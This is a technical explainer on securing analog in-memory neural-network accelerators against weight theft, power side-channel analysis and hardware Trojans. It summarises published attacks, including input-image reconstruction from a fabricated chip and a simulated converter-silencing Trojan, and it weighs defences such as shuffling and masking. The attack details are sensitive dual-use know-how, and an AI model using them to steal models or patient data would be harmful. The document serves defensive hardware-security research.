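# Designing analog neural accelerators to resist weight theft and hardware Trojans

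## How analog neural accelerators compute, and how they are attacked

An analog neural accelerator is a chip that runs a trained neural network by using electric currents or charges to do the arithmetic. Most of the work consists of weighted sums, in which the hardware multiplies each input by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the products. A conventional processor keeps the weights in a separate memory and fetches them when it needs them. Sapui (2026) reports in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators* that fetching one operand from off-chip memory takes 100 to 500 times as much energy as the operation itself. Compute-in-memory hardware avoids most of these transfers by multiplying inside the memory array that holds the weights. Engineers also call such chips neuromorphic, although in the strict sense the term covers only chips whose circuits imitate nerve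 cells.

The weights are often the most expensive part of the chip, because collecting data and training a model take money and time. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without spending either. The inputs can also be sensitive, as with a medical scan. In an analog accelerator, both the weights and the inputs affect the current the chip draws, which an outsider may be able to measure at the supply pins. A supply current that leaks information about secret data is called a power side channel. A hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit added during design or manufacture, can make the theft easier or disable the network.

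### From voltages to a weighted sum

The basic structure is a crossbar, a grid of memory cells with input wires along the rows and output wires down the columns. Each cell has a conductance, measured in siemens, which expresses how easily it passes current and which encodes a weight. By Ohm's law a cell with conductance G passes a current G × V when its row carries a voltage V. By Kirchhoff's current law the currents that enter a column wire add up at its end. Column j therefore delivers

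i_j = Σ_i G_ij · v_i,

which is the weighted sum of the inputs, and every column computes its own sum at the same moment.

Suppose a column has two cells, with conductances of 10 and 40 microsiemens, and both rows are at 0.2 volts. The cells pass 2 and 8 microamperes, so 10 microamperes leave the column. If the second row is grounded, only the first cell conducts, and dividing the column's 2 microamperes by 0.2 volts gives 10 microsiemens, the stored weight. *TraceFormer* (Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues, 2025) bases an attack on this arithmetic. The attacker drives one row and observes one column at a time until the whole array is covered.

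An attacker who can only measure the supply current has difficulty isolating one column. Suppose a second column sits beside the first, with a 30-microsiemens cell on the driven row. That cell draws 6 microamperes, so the supply delivers 8 in total, and the attacker learns that the row's conductances add up to 40 microsiemens but not how they divide between the columns. *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks* (Merkel, 2022) derives the general case. Designers usually store each signed weight as the difference between two conductances, and the supply feeds both cells. If one cell of each pair stays near zero conductance, as Merkel assumes, the attacker learns the sum of the weights' magnitudes for that input but not their signs. In Merkel's simulations, these sums were still a fair guide to which pixel of an image to alter to make a single-layer network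 misclassify it.

### Converters and neurons

The rest of the system is digital, so signals must be converted to analog and back. *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Digital-to-analog converters turn the inputs into voltages, typically one bit at a time over several cycles. The array multiplies and sums, analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn each column's output into a number, and digital logic shifts and adds the partial results. The neuron peripheral consists of the circuits at the edge of the crossbar that convert, threshold or otherwise process the column outputs.

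*Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) simulates a version of a common oscillator-based converter. The circuit copies the column current into an oscillator whose pulse rate rises with the current, and a counter tallies the pulses. Digital circuits draw most of their power when transistors switch, so a larger column output changes the counter's activity and therefore the converter's power draw. Converters are also bulky, so designers often let several columns share one through a multiplexer, which passes on one column at a time. This helps an attacker because it separates the columns that Merkel's total current combines.

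Researchers disagree about the main source of the leak. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues argue that the converter is the weak point, because analog circuits switch little and therefore look robust. In Sapui's model, the main source is the summed array current, smoothed by the wiring and capacitors that deliver power to the array. Neither measured a real resistive array. Sapui simulated one, while Siyadatzadeh and colleagues emulated a converter, using a reconfigurable chip for its digital half and a microcontroller in place of the oscillator. Both could be right for different designs, but the disagreement matters for defence because a converter that draws constant current does not prevent leakage from the current through the cells.

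It also matters because the converter is the worst place to add overhead. *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* reports that ADCs often account for up to 60% of the energy and nearly 80% of the area of such accelerators. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) gives lower figures for the well-known ISAAC architecture, where all the peripheral circuits together take roughly half the energy and a third of the area of a tile (an array with its surrounding circuits). According to the same review, a column of 256 cells with 32 levels each needs log₂(32 × 256) = 13 bits to resolve every possible sum, and once noise sets the limit, each further bit roughly quadruples converter power.

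The column in the worked example uses resistive cells. These may be resistive memory (ReRAM), in which a voltage forms or breaks a conducting filament, or magnetic memory (MRAM), in which the resistance depends on the relative magnetization of two layers. Researchers often call such cells memristors. Both types keep their contents when the power is off, so a stolen chip still holds its weights.

Charge-based designs replace the conductances with capacitors and store the weights as ordinary bits in static memory (SRAM). *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip of this type and reports the first power side-channel measurements of fabricated analog compute-in-memory hardware. Each cell multiplies one input bit by one weight bit and puts 0, 0.45 or 0.9 volts on its capacitor to represent −1, 0 or +1.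 The capacitors in a column form a voltage divider, so the column settles at a voltage that reflects the sum. The supply charges the capacitors in every cycle rather than driving a steady current through the weights, and the charge depends on how many products are nonzero.

In a spiking design, the column feeds a spiking neuron, a circuit that accumulates input charge and emits a pulse when it reaches a threshold. The usual form is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, in which input current charges a capacitor while a leak slowly drains it. When the capacitor's voltage crosses the threshold, a comparator fires and the capacitor resets. Ignoring the leak, 1 microampere charges 1 picofarad to a threshold of 0.5 volts in half a microsecond, and twice the current takes half the time, so the timing of the pulse encodes the size of the current. Sapui points out two exposures: supply current follows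 the firing rate, and designers often derive the threshold from the supply voltage, so a brief dip in the supply changes when the neuron fires.

### Why it helps the attacker that the weights stay put

During inference, an analog accelerator keeps each weight in place as the physical state of a particular cell, and that state is the same for every query. An attacker can therefore submit one input repeatedly, record a power trace each time (the supply current over the course of one computation), and average the traces. The part that depends on the weights repeats exactly, while the random noise shrinks as 1/√N over N traces, so 100 repetitions cut it to a tenth and 10,000 to a hundredth. Relying on noise to hide the weights does little more than delay the attacker, unless the noise changes in a way that averaging cannot remove.

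Scale makes an analog accelerator's weights harder to steal than a cryptographic key. A cryptographic chip guards a key of 128 or 256 bits, whereas a single crossbar of 256 by 256 cells holds 65,536 weights, all active in parallel. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) note in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that many attacks on neural accelerators target the architecture, meaning the number and shape of the layers, instead of the full set of weights. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022) did this for a resistive design, using simulated power traces.

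### Three attackers

The first kind of attacker has physical access to the device. Low-power accelerators end up in cameras, sensors and wearables that anyone can buy. *Analog CiM Security Analysis*, a Delft thesis on reading weights through converter power, starts from this situation. The attacker can put a small resistor in the supply line and record the voltage across it, glitch the supply or the clock to cause errors, or strip the package and probe the wires. Studies differ considerably in what they assume the attacker has. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues assume a sample chip to learn from and access to the supply pins. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues also assume full control of the inputs and a power trace of the converter alone, reasoning that chips of this type usually give their analog parts a separate supply line. A designer can weaken that attack without changing the array by restricting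 control of the inputs or preventing the converter's power from being measured separately.

The second type of attacker shares the hardware but has no physical access to it. When a cloud provider rents out parts of one reconfigurable chip (an FPGA) to several customers, one tenant can build a sensor that detects tiny voltage changes on the shared power network, or a circuit that disturbs the network enough to cause faults in another tenant's circuits. An attacker may need only the power readings that ordinary software can access. *HOMARD* (2026) uses built-in sensors that sample only tens of times a second, far too slowly to catch a memory access lasting nanoseconds, so it repeats the same access until the effect rises above the noise. Designers planning for cloud use should treat the threat to analog arrays as a reasonable extrapolation, since *HOMARD* concerns conventional memory and the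 tenant attacks concern FPGAs.

The third attacker works in the supply chain, at a firm that sells circuit blocks, on the design team or at the factory. This person can see and alter the layout, the geometric description of the chip that goes to the factory. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuit. It has a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which leaks data, corrupts results, drains the battery or stops the chip. Lee and colleagues stress that a well-made trigger responds only to rare events, so routine testing after manufacture is unlikely to set it off.

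These roles can combine, as in the threat model of *ARMOR-IMC* (2026), which pairs an insider who manipulates fabrication to produce defective cells with an outsider who monitors total power. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated Trojan that silences selected converters so that an observer can recover more than 90% of the weights. They also classify attackers by what they know, separately from what they can access. A white-box attacker knows the whole design, a gray-box attacker may know the hardware but not the model, and a black-box attacker knows only the inputs and outputs. A defence that relies on keeping the layout secret does not work against the layout's designer.

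### From traces to weights

The standard statistical attack is correlation power analysis (CPA), which *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) credits to Brier and colleagues in 2004. It tests guesses about a secret. The attacker feeds in known inputs and records a trace for each. For every candidate value of the secret, a simple power model predicts how much power each input should have cost, for example by counting how many bits of a register would flip. The attacker then computes the correlation between the predictions and the measurements,

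ρ = Cov(predicted, measured) / √(Var(predicted) · Var(measured)),

and keeps the candidate with the highest value. Because the method needs a prediction, the attacker normally has to know the network's architecture beforehand.

CPA can fail to distinguish between weights in a crossbar because correlation ignores scale. If only one row varies and the current is exactly proportional to the weight, guesses of 10 and 40 microsiemens predict the same pattern at different amplitudes and score equally well. To tell them apart, the attacker has to calibrate the measurement, vary several rows and compare their contributions, or target a step that is not proportional to the weight, such as the bits of the converter's output.

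A designer wants to know the traces to disclosure, the number of traces an attack needs to recover the secret. Sapui gives a rule of thumb,

N ≈ z² / ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation that the right guess achieves and z expresses the confidence the attacker wants. With z = 5, a correlation of 0.2 gives 25 / 0.04 = 625 traces, and a correlation of 0.02 gives 62,500. The square works both ways: a defence that halves the correlation only quadruples the attacker's work. On a chip that answers a thousand queries a second, 62,500 traces take about a minute to collect.

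The formula assumes that the traces are independent, and temperature drift or slow changes in the cells can break that assumption. It also applies only to correlation-based attacks. In a profiled attack, such as the one by Siyadatzadeh and colleagues, the attacker buys an identical chip, trains a model on traces for which the answers are known, and then needs far fewer traces from the victim.

### What a defence can change

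Hiding makes power consumption constant or noisy, so that it reveals less about the data. A designer can add a dummy load that rises when the real one falls, or run the operations in random order. Hiding lowers ρ in the formula. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) reports that, when a neural network's operations ran in a shuffled order, CPA could not pick out the correct weight components with 50,000 traces, ten times the number collected from the unprotected version.

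Masking splits the secret into random shares instead of altering the power consumption, so that no single value the chip processes depends on the secret. Suppose the weight is 5 and the arithmetic wraps around at 16. If one share is randomly chosen as 11, the other must be 10, because 11 + 10 = 21, which wraps to 5. Either share alone is a random number. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the chip multiplies each share separately, giving 33 and 30, which wrap to 1 and 14 and add up to the correct answer, 15. Masking is awkward in a neural network because deciding whether a result is positive requires information from both shares at once, and because ordinary sums do not wrap around. Lee and colleagues report that this second problem exposed the sign bit in an early masked accelerator, whose designers had to protect it by other means. Column currents in analog arrays do not wrap around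 either, and Lee and colleagues call the transfer of such protections to these arrays an open question.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a chip-specific value from random manufacturing variation, such as slight differences in resistance between cells of the same design. The chip can regenerate this value when it needs a key instead of storing the key in memory, which is useful for locking encrypted weights to a single chip. A PUF does not reduce the information that leaks through the supply current once the weights are in use.

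### What a leakage test can prove

Many designers check a defence with a leakage test, usually TVLA (test vector leakage assessment), a statistical comparison of two sets of traces. One set comes from a fixed input and the other from random inputs. For each moment in the trace the tester computes

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

from the means m, the variances s² and the numbers of traces n. A value beyond 4.5 in either direction signals that power depends on the data.

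A pass means that this comparison, on this many traces, found no difference in the averages. For a given leak, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a chip that reaches 1.5 after 10,000 traces should reach 4.5 after about 90,000. Two sets of traces with equal averages but different spreads also pass. An attacker may also choose better inputs and measuring equipment than the tester did. Testing a chip by attacking it has the same weakness. The security company Rambus (2015) describes black-box evaluation, in which a device passes if the laboratory fails to extract the keys, as simple but limited. Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues point out that a verdict on a product's true security depends on how close the evaluator's strategy comes to the best one available. Failing the test does not show that anyone can recover weights, since the difference may come from the inputs.

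### How to count the cost

Defences take up area, draw power and add delay, and some reduce accuracy. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a defence that raises power by 50% and doubles the time per inference triples the energy. A paper that reports only power would understate that increase. Lee and colleagues find that many published defences for digital accelerators need around twice the area and power or more, even with delay held equal.

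Overhead percentages also depend on the baseline. If converters use 60% of an accelerator's energy, a circuit that makes them use 50% more adds 30% to the total, and either figure can be correctly reported as the overhead. Precision matters even more. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,023.2 trillion operations per second per watt for one array at its lowest precision and 8.4 at a much higher one, a factor of about 120 on the same silicon. An overhead calculated from designs at different bit widths is therefore almost useless for judging the defence. Lee and colleagues, who survey mostly small protected accelerators, many of them running on FPGAs, warn against expecting these overheads to carry over directly to larger designs.

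## Power traces from a fabricated chip and what they reveal

Most of the evidence that analog accelerators leak comes from simulated traces. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured the supply current of a real charge-based chip and reconstructed its input, a brain scan. They did not recover the weights, and they report the result for only one image. The experiment is still useful to designers because it shows how much a regular schedule helps an attacker.

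### The measurement

The macro (an array and its surrounding circuits) measures 275 by 238 micrometres and is made in a 28-nanometre process. It holds 256 rows and 32 columns of weights. Each weight has a sign and five magnitude bits, and each magnitude bit has its own physical column, so the array has 160 physical columns. It computes 256 × 160 = 40,960 one-bit products per cycle, at 200 million cycles a second.

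The macro takes its inputs one bit at a time, starting with the least significant, so 8-bit pixels need eight cycles. The digital logic then weights the eight results by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and adds them up.

Two supply lines feed the capacitors. The 0.9-volt line drives the products that equal +1, while the 0.45-volt line drives those that equal 0 and resets the capacitors between cycles. The researchers put a 10-ohm resistor in each line, amplified the voltage across each resistor and sampled it 25 billion times a second, or 125 times per clock cycle.

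The chip ran VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, to classify magnetic resonance images (MRI). The attack uses only the first layer, which processes the image itself. In that layer, a 3 × 3 filter slides across the image one pixel at a time, and each position takes eight cycles, one for each bit.

### Turning current into a picture

An attacker who knows this schedule can cut the trace into segments, eight for each position in the image. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues took the largest absolute value in each segment and rescaled these values so that the smallest in the whole trace became 0 and the largest became 1. The resulting score estimates how many products were nonzero in that cycle, and so roughly what share of the input bits were 1. They then estimated the brightness at position i as

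b_i = Σ_j 2^j · a_ij, for j from 0 to 7,

where a_ij is the score for bit j. This is the same weighting that the chip's digital logic applies to the column outputs.

Suppose all nine pixels under the filter have a brightness of 200, which is 11001000 in binary. Ideally, the score is 1 in the cycles worth 8, 64 and 128 and 0 in the other five, so the weighted sum is 200. If the pixels differ, each score is the fraction of them with a 1 in that bit position. The weighted sum is then their average brightness, so even a perfect attack of this type produces a slightly blurred copy.

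The researchers compared the images by structural similarity, a measure of how well local brightness, contrast and texture agree. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. A reconstruction from the true input bits scored 0.92 against the original, and the blur probably accounts for most of the shortfall. Reconstructions from the measured traces scored 0.71 for the 0.9-volt line and 0.68 for the 0.45-volt line, and both kept the characteristic structures of the scan. The method used no training on known images and kept only one number per 125 samples, so a more careful attacker would probably do better.

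### Why the input came out first

An input bit reaches all 160 cells in its row. When the bit is 1, every cell in the row that stores a 1 moves charge at once, and these charges add up on the supply lines, so parallel operation strengthens the signal from the inputs. It also makes the signal from any one weight bit hard to detect, because that bit affects only one of the 40,960 products.

That does not make the weights safe. An attacker who controls the inputs can switch on one row and set the rest to 0, so that only 160 products can be nonzero. The total charge drawn should then roughly follow the number of 1s in that row's weight bits, and the charge drawn on the 0.9-volt line should follow only the 1s in positive weights. This is an inference from the circuit, and nobody has tested it on the chip. The attack would yield one count for each row, like the sums in Merkel's crossbar. To recover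 the row's 32 separate weights, the attacker would also need something like the converter traces that Siyadatzadeh and colleagues used.

### How far one macro generalises

The method depends on the first layer being a convolution. A 3 × 3 window fills only a few of the 256 rows, and zeros fill the rest, so each segment corresponds to a small patch of the image. If the first layer were fully connected, every input would enter at once, so the attacker would get only eight segments for the entire image, and the same sum would give a single average brightness. Sensors that feed such networks with a few dozen readings leak much less through this route.

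The similarity scores are also hard to interpret because all brain scans share a dark surround and a bright oval, and Wilhelmstätter and colleagues give no score for a comparison with an unrelated scan. They do not say whether they averaged repeated traces, which an attacker could not do if a clinic's device processed each patient's scan only once. In a finished product, other arrays and digital logic may share the supply lines, and capacitors smooth the current before an outsider can measure it.

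Those reasons suggest that the signal would be weaker in other designs, but not different in kind. Resistive designs also commonly use bit-serial inputs and sliding filters, and an earlier simulation of a resistive design produced the same result.

### What simulations had predicted

In *PowerGAN*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated a resistive accelerator for detecting tumours in brain scans. They combined the power of the eight bit cycles with the same weights, 1 to 128. For each cycle they kept the power of the array while it computes and the total energy of the conversions that follow. The array power gave the more detailed picture because it is proportional to the products, while the converter energy is a single total for all 128 columns of a tile. Protecting only the converters would therefore have left the more detailed array power exposed.

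They also tested adding random noise as a defence, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the largest signal. At 20%, the raw reconstruction showed only noise inside the outline of the skull. The researchers then used 3,143 scans to train and test a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Given the noisy power data, the model restored the tumour and the large structures of the brain.

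Some of the finer folds were missing, and others appeared where the patient had none. A network trained on brain scans can fill gaps with plausible anatomy, so a sharp image does not prove that all of its detail came from the trace. But the position of a particular patient's tumour has to come from the trace. Noise at this level therefore did not protect the medically important part of the image, at least against an attacker who could collect training traces from similar scans.

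*Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* had earlier shown that simulated power traces can reveal a network's structure. The attacker records the power of each tile separately while the chip runs an unknown model, in this case LeNet, a small image classifier spread over 23 tiles. Tiles that start together belong to the same layer. A tile that processes many input vectors in a row belongs to a convolutional layer, and one that processes a single vector belongs to a fully connected layer.

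The number of conversions shows how many columns hold weights. A full tile needed 16 conversions from each of its converters, and one tile stopped after 12, so it used 96 of its 128 columns. That tile and three full ones split the layer's outputs between them, and each weight took up four columns, so the layer had (3 × 128 + 96) / 4 = 120 outputs. The researchers then inferred from average power how many rows were in use and worked out the filter sizes from that, and the result matched LeNet.

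Measuring a single tile on a real chip would require etching away the protective layer to reach the metal lines, or using an electromagnetic probe fine enough to cover only one tile. Noise also weakened this attack. At 10 billion samples a second, counting conversions still worked with 2 milliwatts of noise but failed on the fully connected layers with 3 milliwatts. At 500 million samples a second, it failed on those layers with 1 milliwatt. The attack failed on these layers first because they run only once per image, whereas a convolution repeats the same pattern at every position.

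Merkel simulated a second way to use the supply current to craft adversarial inputs (images altered slightly to cause a misclassification). It requires an attacker who can see the network's outputs. The attacker queries the target, trains a copy to reproduce both its outputs and its current, and uses the copy to design the altered images. On handwritten digits, the power data increased the target's loss of accuracy by up to about 20% when the attacker could see the raw outputs. The benefit was smaller when the attacker saw only the predicted label. On small colour photographs, the best gain was about 6%, and most comparisons showed no significant difference.

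The advantage also faded once the number of queries exceeded the number of pixels, 784, because the raw outputs alone are then enough to calculate the weights. These results apply to an ideal single-layer crossbar. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a later study by Merkel and Su that extends the approach to multilayer networks, again in simulation. Withholding raw outputs is a simple first response, and it also prevents attackers from calculating the weights directly from those outputs.

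### Simulated and measured traces

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured how well parallel operation hides weights in digital hardware. They built a unit on an FPGA in which a variable number of multipliers receive the same input, each with its own weight, and used CPA to try to recover the weights from the unit's total power consumption. In an idealised simulation, the attack worked with up to about 15 multipliers. On the FPGA, it failed with eight or more, even with 100,000 traces, although about 20,000 had been enough to recover the weights of a single multiplier.

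The simulation made the attack look easier than it was, because it assumed no noise and counted only the power of the registers that store results. It gave a correlation of 1 for a single multiplier, while the real circuit gave about 0.79 at the second multiplication and 0.6 at the eighth. Brosch and colleagues also had to slow the FPGA to 1 megahertz, because at higher speeds the capacitors on the supply line mixed the power of neighbouring cycles.

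The simulation also left out a possible leak from input loading. On the real FPGA, the attack on the first multiplication failed even with only one multiplier, because the circuit loaded the next input at the same moment and that loading dominated the trace. The loading hinders someone trying to steal weights, but it could help someone trying to steal inputs, and no defence designed from that simulation would have covered it.

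The number eight does not apply to analog arrays, which have no such registers and in which an attacker can shut off whole rows. But a simulated defence, like a simulated attack, covers only the effects that someone put into the model.

Further measurements on fabricated analog chips are scarce. Sorrentino and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2026, find that measurements under realistic device variation, noise and temperature remain limited, and note that nobody has validated the LeNet attack on fabricated resistive hardware. Recent work on analog circuits still relies on simulations. Pal, Sapui and Tahoori, in *Side Channel Vulnerability Analysis of Flexible Neuromorphic Circuits*, simulated small classifiers made from thin-film transistors on flexible material, including noise and the wiring that delivers power. A trained network recovered the inputs of the analog versions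 with 90–95% success after 8,000 to 9,000 traces, while CPA on the digital versions reached 70–85% after 4,000 to 5,000.

*DExiM* reports tests on commercial resistive, magnetic and ferroelectric memory chips, in which the electrical impedance measured from the power network varied with the stored data. These chips store ordinary bits and do no arithmetic, so the result does not show that anyone can read analog weights this way. It does suggest that a resistive accelerator could leak information about its weights while idle, when a defence that balances power during inference would have no effect.

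### Breaking up the schedule

Wilhelmstätter and colleagues call for countermeasures but test none. The aims of the project behind the measurement include proposing and evaluating them, according to its Ulm University web page, *Secure mixed signal neural networks*. The attack suggests starting with the information it relies on. The clock shows where each segment begins, the order of the bits gives the segment's weight in the sum, and the path of the filter gives its place in the image. An attacker who lacks any one of these cannot apply the formula as it stands.

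*Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* proposes several ways to disturb the schedule, but doesn't test them or quantify their overhead. Random start times and dummy tiles would hide the order of the layers, and dummy input bits would hide the size of the output, with added power use and delay. Fake conversions would make a partly used tile look full. Dummy conductances or a different placement of the weights would even out the array's power, but the dummies need spare columns and the new placement takes more preparation.

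In the LeNet layer with 120 outputs, four of the 16 tiles stop after 12 conversions, so adding fake conversions to bring them up to 16 increases the layer's total by about 7%. The first convolution has only six output channels, which occupy 24 columns and need three conversions. Bringing that tile up to 16 multiplies its converters' work by more than five at every position of the filter. The added work falls mostly on small layers that run often. A designer could reduce it by padding to a few standard sizes, but this would still reveal each layer's approximate size.

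Shuffling goes further, because it changes the order for every image. The available tests used other hardware, so its value against the attack on the Ulm chip is an inference. The simplest version would process the eight bits in random order, and the digital logic would multiply each bit's result by the right power of two. An attacker could still add up the eight scores without scaling them by powers of two and learn how many 1s the pixels contain. The resulting image would badly distort brightness, since 127 has seven 1s in binary and 128 has one, but many outlines would survive.

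Shuffling the order in which the filter visits positions in the image should protect the image better, because the attacker would obtain a list of brightness values without knowing where they belong. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, storing a random order takes 65,536 entries of 16 bits, or 128 kilobytes, unless a circuit generates the order during the computation. The next layer would also have to wait for nearly the whole output of the first, which would prevent much of the overlap between layers that designers use to raise throughput.

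The tests on conventional processors are encouraging but small. In *BlackJack* (2023), a copy made with weights stolen from a shuffled network had 11.7% accuracy, against 92.9% for the original. The attack used 200 traces, twice as many as it needed without shuffling. But if shuffling spreads an operation over 16 time slots, the correlation in any one slot falls to about a sixteenth, so the attacker needs about 256 times as many traces, or about 25,600 instead of 100. The test was too small to show whether the defence would withstand an attack of that size.

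The circuit that chooses the order must not leak it either. *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites a hardware shuffler for the encryption scheme Kyber that showed no leakage in TVLA with 10 million electromagnetic traces, so preventing this leak looks manageable. But shuffling positions does little against an attacker who chooses inputs to learn about the weights. If every pixel of the image has the same value, nearly every position of the filter produces the same input vector, so the order of processing makes no difference.

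## A Trojan that isolates single weights for power analysis

An accelerator's many columns draw power from a shared supply line, which gives the weights some protection from a thief who can measure only the total. A hardware Trojan can remove this protection by disabling the circuits whose power draw hides that of a single weight. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, designed and simulated such a Trojan for resistive accelerators and similar designs. (eNVM stands for emerging non-volatile memory, meaning newer kinds of memory that keep their contents without power.) They also suggest several defences but did not test most of them.

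The attack has two stages, which different people can carry out. Someone in the supply chain adds the Trojan, without needing to know which weights the chip will hold. Later, someone who knows the input that activates it buys a finished product, switches the Trojan on and records the supply current. This person knows the network's structure but not its weights. The attack works even if a trustworthy company loads the weights, because the Trojan is already in the chip. Encrypting the weights whenever the power is off doesn't prevent the attack, because a running chip needs at least one layer in readable form.

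### Silencing all converters but one

The simulated chip uses integrate-and-fire converters, which emit pulses much like a spiking neuron, with added logic that turns the pulses into a number. The pulse rate rises with the column current. Each pulse makes transistors switch, so the pulse rate appears as a frequency in the supply current.

When an attacker drives a single row, each column carries the current of one cell. On an unmodified chip, all the converters then pulse at once, each at a rate that depends on a different unknown weight. The active Trojan cuts off the input to every converter but one, so only one pulse rate remains. The attacker compares the frequencies in the power trace with a library of reference traces for known currents, picks the best match and converts that current into a weight. Repeating this for other rows and converters gives the rest of the weights.

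The attack works best if converters use most of the chip's power. Wu and colleagues put their share at over 80%, but the work they cite for this is about power attacks on convolutional network accelerators. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) gives a figure of up to 60% for recent analog chips. The difference is not very important, because a single active converter accounts for a small share of the chip's power in either case. Suppose that 100 converters use 60% of the power and that a silenced converter uses none. With 99 silenced, the remaining converter accounts for 0.6 / 40.6, or about 1.5%, of what the chip still draws. If the converters use 80% of the power, its share is about 4%.

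In both cases, most of the remaining power goes to the clock, the drivers and the digital logic. An attacker can record that background separately and subtract it. The pulses of the other 99 converters would be much harder to subtract, because they depend on weights that the attacker doesn't know either.

Sharing converters between columns separates the columns for the attacker and also makes the Trojan smaller, because the Trojan needs a payload at each converter. If eight columns share each converter, a Trojan in a 128-column array needs only 16 payloads. But designers do not have to share converters. *In-Memory ADC-Based Nonlinear Activation Quantization for Efficient In-Memory Computing* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter that adds only 3.3% to the area of the array and reads all 128 columns at once. A Trojan would need about 128 payloads to silence columns individually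 in that design.

Some power attacks can work without a Trojan. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues inferred the output of their emulated 8-bit converter from power traces with 93% accuracy. The Delft thesis *Analog CiM Security Analysis* reports recovering all 128 weights of a 32-by-4 crossbar from the power of its converters, although each weight had only three possible values. The attack by Siyadatzadeh and colleagues requires measuring converter power separately, which the Trojan makes unnecessary. Putting the converters on the same supply line as the rest of the chip therefore hinders their attack on an unmodified chip but does little once the Trojan is present.

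### What the simulation recovered

Wu and colleagues trained a network on simulated arrays to recognise handwritten digits, with about 93% accuracy. It had 400 inputs, one for each black or white pixel, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which makes 400 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 41,000 weights. The array model included irregular programming and variation between cells. The researchers simulated the converters transistor by transistor in a 65-nanometre process and added noise to imitate a processor on the same chip. Their reference library also accounted for differences in manufacturing, voltage and temperature.

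They tested four memory technologies. EpiRAM stores a weight by moving silver through a silicon-germanium crystal, and phase-change memory does so by switching a material between crystalline and glassy states. The other two were a resistive memory made of tantalum and hafnium oxides and a ferroelectric transistor, whose conductance depends on the polarisation of a thin layer.

According to the paper, the attack recovers more than 90% of the weights whichever technology the chip uses, but that figure depends on the converter as well as the attack. In the paper's results, adding two bits of resolution to the converter raised recovery from 94.4% to 97.8% for EpiRAM and from 64.1% to 97.1% for the ferroelectric transistor. At 64.1%, the attacker misses about 14,700 of the 41,000 weights, compared with about 1,200 at 97.1%.

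The missing weights are small, so their current is too weak to make the converter fire. In the stolen copy, Wu and colleagues set these weights to the lowest conductance. The recovered weights are approximate, because weights within the same converter step look identical.

Even so, with 5-bit converters, which have 32 steps, the copy's accuracy was within 2.65 percentage points of the original's for all four technologies. Some copies were more accurate than the original, which the researchers attribute to the original's training having settled on a poor solution. Another possible reason is that setting the smallest weights to a minimum resembles pruning, a common way to compress networks that often reduces accuracy only slightly. A defence that hides only the small weights may therefore lower the recovery rate considerably without making the stolen network much less accurate.

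This network is an easy target because its first layer holds 40,000 of the 41,000 weights, and the attacker controls the rows of that layer directly through the image. In the standard version of VGG-16, the network that ran on the Ulm chip, the first layer holds only 1,728 of about 138 million weights. To read a later layer, the attacker would need images that switch on one of its rows at a time, or access to signals inside the chip. Wu and colleagues leave more complex models to future work.

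The paper's stated frequency resolution of about 250 kilohertz also looks inconsistent with its simulation settings. The simulation samples the signal every 100 picoseconds and divides the spectrum into 4,096 bins, which gives a resolution of 1.2 to 2.4 megahertz, depending on how the bins are counted. If the resolution is that coarse, an attacker may need longer recordings to distinguish neighbouring steps.

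### How well the Trojan hides

The evidence on stealth covers only the dormant Trojan. Wu and colleagues compared the simulated power spectra of a clean chip and an infected one over 400 read cycles. The signal-to-noise ratio differed by less than 1.75 decibels, or a factor of at most 1.5 in power. Whether a tester would notice this depends on how much clean chips differ from one another, which a comparison of two simulated chips cannot show. That variation may be large, since Sorrentino and colleagues warn that device variability, drift and noise can mask a Trojan's effects.

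The researchers also set an area limit of 0.5%, taken from earlier work on Trojan detection. Wu and colleagues' conference slides give a total overhead of 0.28% to 0.87%, so some versions exceed the limit. A more selective trigger takes up more area, so the attacker has to weigh size against the risk of accidental activation.

The two documents also differ on that risk. The paper reports one false activation in 1,000 random test inputs, while the slides put the rate far below one in 10,000. If each input has an independent chance p of activating the Trojan, the chance that n inputs all fail to activate it is about e^(−np). At the paper's rate, a fairly short test of 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly activate the Trojan, since the chance of missing it is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The same test could easily miss it at the slides' lower rate, since the chance of a miss is 37%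 at one in 10,000 and 99% at one in a million.

A tester who activates the Trojan must also notice the silent converter to detect it. Random patterns are also a poor guide to how often the Trojan would activate by accident in a finished product, since real images are far from random. If that happened, the Trojan would stay on until something switched it off, and the owner might see a sudden drop in accuracy.

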